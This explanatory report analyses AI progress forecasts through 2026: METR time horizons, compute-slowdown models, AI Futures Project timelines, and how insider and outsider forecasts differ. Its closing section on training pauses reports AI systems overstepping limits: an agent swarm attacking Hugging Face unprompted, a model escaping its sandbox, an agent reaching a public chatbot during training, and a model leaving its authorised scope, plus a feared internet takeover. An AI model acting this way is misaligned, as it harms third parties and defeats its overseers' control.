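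Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, letting a task's difficulty vary more flexibly with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

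Later doublings of the time horizon were bigger gains in ability than earlier ones, which strengthens the case that progress sped up. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours, it doubled every three and a half months.

METR released a harder suite in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks, described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months or so, which is tenfold growth a year. So the old ceiling of 16 hours no longer limits the measure. The table gives the date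 of a working month from different starting points:

| Starting point | Doublings left | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, April 2026 | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 hours at 80%, April 2026 | 5.4 | January 2028 | mid-2029 |

The first two rows agree on the fast trend, as they should if it has continued. Unless the trend breaks within a few months, AI models will therefore likely reach 50% reliability in 2027 on tasks that take a person a working month.

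One reason to expect a slowdown is that RL drove much of the acceleration. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. As of November the horizon figures showed no slowdown, though one would be visible only after two or three new models.

### A working month of what?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He stresses that its tasks are unrealistic, as METR had acknowledged. A program scores them, they involve no interaction with other people, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely do lasting harm. He also objects that METR timed a very small group of people, many of them from its own circles.

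"Almost nothing" is too strong, since models that complete longer coding tasks have also become more useful to programmers. But the gap he describes is real, and METR's new suite shows some of it on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a research lead's job is similar to choosing what to evaluate next, so these failures matter more for automating AI research than another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks.

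Naam has tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published on how often their models succeed at real tasks from their researchers. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months at the fast rate. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so the delay would be getting longer.

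Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks on generally skilled programmers, and by one estimate a specialist who already knows the code can be ten times faster. Adjusting for that leaves a factor of three or four. The 80% threshold accounts for some of the rest. If a fair number of real requests fail whatever their length, say because the researcher forgot to give the model some context, success falls only slowly with task length and k is small. With an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, the 50% horizon is about an hour if k is 1, four hours if k is 0.5, and 68 hours if k is 0.25. If a lab's models fail one short task in five for lack of context, the lab can probably fix that sooner than it could fix an inability to sustain long work.

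Still, Naam's figures, unlike METR's, come from the work that forecasters most want AI to automate. A forecaster who uses METR's trend should add time to account for this difference, and a year or two seems reasonable on this evidence.

### If compute stops growing so fast

A more basic weakness of horizon trends is that they cover years in which compute grew at a steady, very high rate. There are good reasons to doubt that this growth can continue until 2030. Construction time limits it, as do the money and chip supply described earlier. Writing for Epoch in 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that larger clusters take longer to plan, power and construct, and that companies unsure of the return won't order several size increases ahead. If a lab waits for the results of each tenfold increase before committing to the next, and each increase takes 18 months, its compute grows 4.6-fold a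 year. If each takes two and a half years, growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, even with unlimited money.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute and bring diminishing returns. They then add two observations, that time horizons and R&D compute both grew at constant rates until 2025. From these it follows that

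future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. A slowdown hurts twice over, because the lab gets a smaller training run and fewer experiments with which to improve it.

The model was tested by examining how the horizon changes with compute within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but hardly in method. A single slope fitted both families well. With no change in algorithms, ten times the training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, though the growth levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

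The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models can then do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach them after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off is real, the delays lengthen, and even week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

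Astra reached a horizon of about a working week within a year of the paper, so the paper's dates are already outdated. If horizons had stood at 40 hours in September 2026 and growth had immediately slowed to half the trend rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month at the end of 2027, only seven or eight months later than on the original trend. The acceleration in horizons also weakens the theory slightly. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute should have started growing nearly twice as fast in 2024, and nothing suggests that it did. RL gave labs a new way to use compute, and the model has no term for that.

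A slowdown late in the decade would still have little effect on a milestone that models will reach by 2028, but it could delay by years one that looked ten doublings away.

How much a slowdown matters also depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. In a forecast from past trends, that rate makes no difference as long as everything continues, because a faster rate only means that each unit of effective compute bought less ability. It does matter once compute growth changes. Take the ECI's rise of about 15 points a year, and suppose the growth in training compute falls by half on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5 times a year to 2.1:

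| Gain from algorithms | ECI points a year after the slowdown |
|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 10.7 |
| 6 times a year | 11.6 |
| 16 times a year | 12.4 |
| 60 times a year | 13.0 |

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate with less compute for experiments. Under that assumption, people who believe that progress comes mostly from algorithms can be relaxed about chip supply. In Whitfill's model, algorithmic progress slows too, and the gain is 7.5 points a year in every row. Adding human researchers to the model helps only slightly, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. So the question is again whether research depends more on chips or on ideas. Whitfill and colleagues say that their assumption rules out a runaway feedback loop in software alone.

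### The AI Futures Project's model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it would happen.

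The team replaced the model behind the scenario that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before then.

The new model is a feedback loop. Human engineers and AI agents supply coding labour. Coding labour and research compute determine how many experiments a lab can run, and neither can fully replace the other. What the lab learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and reading their results. These lessons make the lab's software more efficient, with diminishing returns. More efficient software increases effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI agents are.

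To derive a date from the loop, the team has to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It counts this milestone as reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the team relied on time horizons alone, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about whether the horizon trend will bend upwards.

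In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They prefer the other, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

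Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how far the date moves when one input changes and the other two stay the same:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
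| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers. METR thinks that range is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The uplift of 4 comes from Anthropic's survey of its staff.

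The method defines its endpoint more clearly than time horizons do, but its doubling time rests on poor data. The team derived it partly from staff estimates at Anthropic that rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The team argues, fairly, that steady exaggeration would not affect the trend, but a change in who answered or in how the answers were averaged would affect it.

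All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he guessed all the inputs with the same picture of the near future in mind, so the agreement shows that his views are consistent more than that they are right. His median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and moved slightly earlier again in August. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

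AI Futures Project also graded its *AI 2027* scenario that month and found that real-world progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

### After METR's report

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic sharply changed the team's view. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

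They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. This milestone is harder than an automated coder. A company with such a system would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors reached the new dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
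|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speedup | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only loop | during 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

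For the last method, the authors ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and discarded every run that did not reach a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. Of a thousand runs with Kokotajlo's August inputs, fewer than 40 would meet that condition. The method is sound if the model is right and only its inputs are uncertain. But a measurement this unlikely under the model may mean that the model itself is wrong, in which case the remaining runs are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

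Most of the other methods rely on the same evidence. Anthropic's staff reported the speedups, Anthropic's own models rated the level of automation, and METR's 1.7 depends on data that Anthropic removed. If Anthropic is overestimating how much AI helps, most of the dates in the table are too early.

The 1.7 figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be only 1.23. The result is about the same if METR's main figure of 1.9 is right but AI gets only a third of the credit, as Tadepalli's objection allows. A speedup of 1.2 would be close to what the August model predicted, and the dates from August would change little.

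The speedup's rate of change is even less certain, because nobody measured the speedup in May with access close to what METR had in the autumn. Adding the requirement that the speedup was 1.2 in May makes the forecast dates later. If the speedup rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the part above one grew 3.5-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. If the speedup in May was instead 1.4, the part above one doubled only about every seven months.

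Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update was in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says people who needed METR's report to take the possibility seriously should have changed their minds months earlier. His estimate fits the evidence better than a 2027 median does. One report with its key figures removed can justify moving a forecast by a year or so, but a three-year move depends on the 1.7 being close to right and on the curve through it continuing to steepen.

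## What lab insiders and outside forecasters expect, and why they differ

By late 2026, some outsiders expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than people at the labs did. Experts in large surveys expected advanced AI around the middle of the century. These groups have different information and incentives, and they are also forecasting different things.

### Who expects what

Few insiders give probabilities, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, does. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, he put the chance of AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI has set a goal, which is not a forecast, of having an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress".

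Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish have both spent years on pre-training. Kaplan told the Guardian in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years. McCandlish is more guarded. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he wrote in November that AI was making the company's research faster but that he could not easily quantify the gain.

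Among outsiders, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panels of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, has two long-running questions on general AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, though that was in 2023. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) gives a probability for the full automation of AI research.

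Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Ramez Naam doubts that an explosion in AI progress has begun. He found that models do far worse on researchers' real requests than on benchmarks.

Former insiders disagree about timelines. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving research, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, expects it much sooner.

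| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insiders** | | | |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | November 2026 | A burst of fundamental advances in pre-training | Conceivable "as soon as 2027" |
| OpenAI | 2026 | An AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | Goal of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by end of 2028 |
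| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners | Could be a few years away or less |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | December 2025 | AI can do most white-collar work | Two to three years |
| **Former insiders** | | | |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
| AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
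| **Outsiders** | | | |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | A bit below 30% by end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
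| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence | Not through large language models; no date |

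The expert panel is more sceptical than its median year of 2050 suggests. That median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts think is 80% likely, so their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

### How people near the runs reason

Lab employees use models the public has not seen, sometimes for months. Brinsa points out that the useful date for these models is the day most Anthropic employees get them, because it puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Labs also have some idea of what comes next. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic shared, which includes forecasts of a future model's results.

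Lab insiders' own jobs have changed too. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude, mainly the tedious parts. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, quotes one who felt they were coming to work "to put myself out of a job". Fourteen months later, staff said in Slack polls that the best internal model made them twelve times as productive. After living through that year, it is natural to expect another like it. Anthropic reasons in much the same way in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which starts from the accelerating growth in the length of tasks that models can complete and goes on to AI that builds itself.

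Pachocki gives a more specific argument in the essay that OpenAI published with its loss curve. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began once it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki and others who had worked in mathematics saw one answer after another to questions they had long thought about, all in a single Slack thread. He infers that a somewhat better model can change a field this suddenly. Deep learning also has a history of simple insights that people missed for years, so a future model might find many such insights at once.

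Two past cases support his view. Kaplan's team misjudged how to divide compute partly because of which parameters they counted, and in RL, computing a single layer at higher precision raised the ceiling on a model's pass rate. A tireless reader of code and papers might well have found either the counting problem or the precision fix earlier.

The analogy is weaker for checking results, because even a long proof can be verified without a cluster, whereas an idea for pre-training has to be tested in an experiment. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 ideas. At the prices used earlier ($2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation), testing each one with 10^21 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million in total, and retesting the best 50 with 10^23 FLOP each would cost another $11 million. Together, that is about 0.2% of the $5.9 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in half a year.

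But small tests can pick the wrong ideas, as they did for Kaplan's team. If telling the 50 finalists apart takes runs of 10^25 FLOP, the cost rises to about $1.1 billion, and the runs would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly eight months. Improvements can also overlap, so two changes that each save 20% of the compute can save less together than their separate results suggest. In mathematics, by contrast, each solved problem adds to the total, and failed attempts can be ignored.

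So an avalanche in 2027 requires insights whose value can be seen in small experiments. Some insights meet that condition. Pachocki says only that such an avalanche is conceivable, and he concedes that his field depends on experiments more than mathematics does. Someone whose median forecast is 2032 could agree with all of his argument, because he is describing an early possibility rather than the most likely date.

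### Different questions, different dates

AI Impacts provides the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. The researchers' median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines doing every occupation. The dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

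The two Metaculus dates are four years apart for a better reason, which is that the question with the later date requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car, so it depends on progress in robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work but covers every other occupation, so its date depends on whichever of those is hardest for AI. These requirements have little to do with whether AI can take over research at Anthropic.

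Clark and Redwood come closest to forecasting the same thing. Clark put the chance that AI will build its successor without people by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Redwood put the chance of full automation of AI R&D, which is nearly the same milestone, at a bit below 30% by the same date.

To convert those probabilities into median dates, we have to assume how the yearly chance changes over time. If it is constant from May 2026, Clark's median is about May 2028 and Redwood's is mid-2031, three years later. But a constant chance would imply about 43% for Clark by the end of 2027, and he said about 30%. A yearly chance that rises steadily from zero fits both of his figures almost exactly. It puts his median around September 2028 and Redwood's around January 2030, about 16 months later.

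Matching the definitions therefore shrinks the gap from 22 years (Clark against the expert panel) to between one and three. The comparison somewhat overstates how much insiders and outsiders agree, because Redwood is an AI safety organisation whose staff follow the labs closely. The experts on the panel might also give a much later date for automated AI research if asked.

Kaplan's and the panel's forecasts for ordinary white-collar work probably still differ widely. Kaplan expected AI to be capable of most of it by 2027 or 2028, whereas the panel's date is for when AI excels at all of it. Even if that difference in wording explains half the gap, their forecasts would still be a decade apart.

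### What inside access changed

METR's experience is close to an experiment on how private information affects forecasts. The group's researchers had followed AI progress for years from outside the company, then spent eleven weeks with data that other outsiders lacked.

The METR staff on the project had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi. After seeing the data, most of them thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though NDTV reports that some disagreement remained within the team. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who did not have METR's access, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

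METR's staff had initially held different views. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 to estimate the change in their total output. If coding was half the job, people kept dividing their time as before, and code and other work can partly replace each other in the standard way, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. If coding was a third of the job, output doubles. Every model Kwa tried gave a factor of more than 2, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

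His colleagues disagreed, and Kwa's readers on LessWrong explained one way he could be wrong. If each piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and coding was half the job, even instant coding can only double output. Eight times as much code would then mean that people were writing a lot of code they didn't need. One reader said their team now tests product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before.

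Kwa's measure was also narrower than the one in METR's report. Under Tadepalli's formula, Greenblatt's range corresponds to multiplying research labour by 1.3 to 1.6 if compute is unchanged, so Greenblatt and Kwa disagreed by less than the gap between their headline figures.

On the main index, surprisingly little of METR's change of mind came from secret data. Anthropic's public system cards had already given figures of 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and, six weeks before METR's report, at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5. These were not far below METR's 1.9, which is why Zvi complained that people should have changed their minds sooner.

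That is a little unfair, because the company was preparing to sell shares and had an interest in the claim, so outsiders had reason to discount it until someone independent had checked it. The public evidence was also ambiguous. In the spring, Todd saw revenue at the frontier companies (excluding Gemini) growing at an annualised 8 times, up from 4.7 times in 2025, but still thought it too early to call this an acceleration. By November, he was extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. METR's access mattered partly because it made Anthropic's statements believable.

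In principle, private information could still shift a forecast by years. Seeing a model four months early moves a forecast by about four months if everyone extends the same trend, but much further if it changes the trend. For example, a Redwood Research post examined the claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The author's median forecast for an automated coder was four years away, and would have dropped by about 2.7 years, to about 1.3, if the claim were true.

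Because Anthropic removed some of the evidence from METR's report, readers can't tell which facts changed the researchers' minds, or whether the same facts would change other people's. Anthropic also finished new models while METR was there, so some of the team might have come to expect faster progress just by waiting for the next release.

A British parliamentary committee has tried to obtain the unredacted report. After Anthropic declined to hand it over, the committee's chair wrote to the company on 4 December, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee. Having a second group of readers with different starting views review the full report would be the best available test of METR's conclusion.

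### Who joins a lab, and who pays them

People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to want a job building it. If this explained the gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, insiders would have held their views before they joined, as some did. Kokotajlo published a detailed and fairly aggressive scenario for the years up to 2026 in August 2021, before OpenAI hired him. Anthropic's founders had already committed their careers to scaling. LeCun, who never believed that language models would lead to human-level AI, left Meta to start a company based on a different approach.

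A person's background can shift a forecast by decades without any private information. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. But selection can't explain why METR's staff changed their minds, since they were the same people before and after. Selection affects outsiders too, because neither the people who forecast AI on Metaculus nor the employees of AI safety organisations are a random sample.

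Sceptics' first explanation for the difference is money. Investors pay more for a company that may soon automate research, and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Yet its public statement in August, that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two, was more cautious than its private one. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low figure, since a higher one would have brought it closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

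Something similar had happened in February, when Anthropic argued that its models were not close to automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of just 16 staff. METR objected in May that the argument also overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly well before it was fully automated. Its later report describes this kind of acceleration. So commercial incentives distort what labs say, but the direction depends on whether they are talking to investors or explaining why their models are safe enough.

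A lab's spending is better evidence of its beliefs than its public statements are. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, which would be reckless if he privately expected progress to stall. But he refused to buy as much as he would if he were certain that AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners would arrive and earn money on schedule. Both decisions are consistent with him sincerely thinking early dates are likely and knowing he could be off by a year or more.

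Kokotajlo's case also counts against a purely financial explanation, because he was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares to keep the right to criticise the company. On the sceptical side, LeCun's new company benefits if investors lose faith in language models.

### Seeing AI mainly through code

People at labs do work that suits current AI unusually well, because a program can test most code and the developers built the models partly for their own use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, raises this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that METR's horizon for Claude Mythos Preview covered software tasks at a 50% success rate, and does not measure whether the model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how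 many real online freelance jobs an AI can complete.

Karpathy has a related worry, which comes from his years working on self-driving cars. He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time comes early, and each further nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work again. A model that fails half the time can be very useful to someone who checks every output, but it is of little use to a customer who can't check.

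Insiders may also misjudge how much AI speeds up coding itself. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had cut their task times by about 20%, but it had increased them by about 19%. METR (2026) reports an average overestimate of 40 percentage points, though it still considers surveys useful alongside other evidence.

That result is old, and the study has become hard to repeat. METR (2026) found that more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The refusals also suggest that AI helps, since people rarely turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down, although some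 developers in 2025 plainly misjudged whether it did.

How much this bias matters depends on the milestone. Redwood's author predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. In the same post, the author gave less than a 30% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028. Anyone who finds both forecasts plausible thinks that much of AI research is unlike the coding at which models excel, and law, medicine and management surely differ from that coding even more.

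### Who has been right

Outsiders have repeatedly underestimated what future models could do. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress was much faster than either group predicted.

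Insiders have tended to overestimate how quickly those abilities would change the world. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. According to Shibu, Amodei said that same month that AI would write all code for software engineers within a year.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters, 2021: best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022 | 50.3% | Far too slow |
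| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of gold-medal level at the Olympiad by the end of 2025 (experts: 8.6%) | Two labs reached it in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes all code within a year | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, by the company's count | Too fast |
| Anthropic, 2025: Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | In October 2026, AI could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training without human help | Probably too fast |
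| METR's staff, 2026: no substantial acceleration at Anthropic | About 2 times, by their own later estimate | Too slow |

Amodei's forecast about programming was wrong even for Anthropic, which must be among the heaviest users of AI for coding. But a forecast of little change would have been further off.

Insiders have been most accurate on the narrow question of what a training run will produce. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, for example, was almost exact. Insiders have also sometimes underestimated the pace of growth, as when Anthropic reserved too little compute for its customers in 2026. In a post that ETV Bharat reprinted, McCandlish says Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating when it began the process behind METR's study earlier that year. He said so only afterwards, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a prediction recorded beforehand.

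Careful trend-followers made forecasts that became outdated when the trend sped up. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's time horizons were, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI. This was right at the time. With a horizon of about an hour in early 2025 and a doubling every seven months, models would reach a horizon of one working month in mid-2029. The doubling time has since shortened, and the same calculation now gives 2027. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* called 80% reliability on month-long tasks unlikely by the start of 2028. On the faster trend, models would reach that level in January 2028.

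The sceptics' record is harder to score because nobody agreed in advance which tasks would count. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, also from May 2025, Marcus disputed a claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. Models passed the one-hour mark on clean software tasks well before the deadline, but Naam's figures for 2026 still show them reliably handling only tasks well under an hour long when the tasks are real requests from researchers. Both sides can find support in these results.

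This pattern is a reason to add time to insiders' predicted dates for changes in the wider economy, where customers, regulators and habits slow adoption. It is a weaker reason to do so for automated AI research, since a lab can use a new model in its own research the day it is ready.

Clark's and Redwood's forecasts can eventually be scored, but Pachocki's "conceivably" can't, because it is compatible with either outcome. The usual method takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower scores are better. If AI research is fully automatic by the end of 2028, Clark scores 0.16 and Redwood about 0.49. If it isn't, Clark scores 0.36 and Redwood about 0.09.

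## Training pauses and proposed limits in 2026

Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed training because they worried about what their next models might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

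He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. With today's models, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. By August, some employees at leading labs were already calling for a slowdown, in an open letter also titled *Pacing the Frontier* (mentioned in Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

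### What the labs held back

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. This first pause lasted two weeks and applied to RL for models that OpenAI was preparing to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

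In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down together with rival labs, though agreement might be hard to reach (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. One of the incidents behind the pause involved an agent that got access to a public chatbot during a training task (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

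Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November to January, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He wanted better protection for the model's parameters and better alignment before training began. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its RL, pre-training and inference teams, and is moving over 100 more. The company is also reviewing its RL environments and pre-training data.

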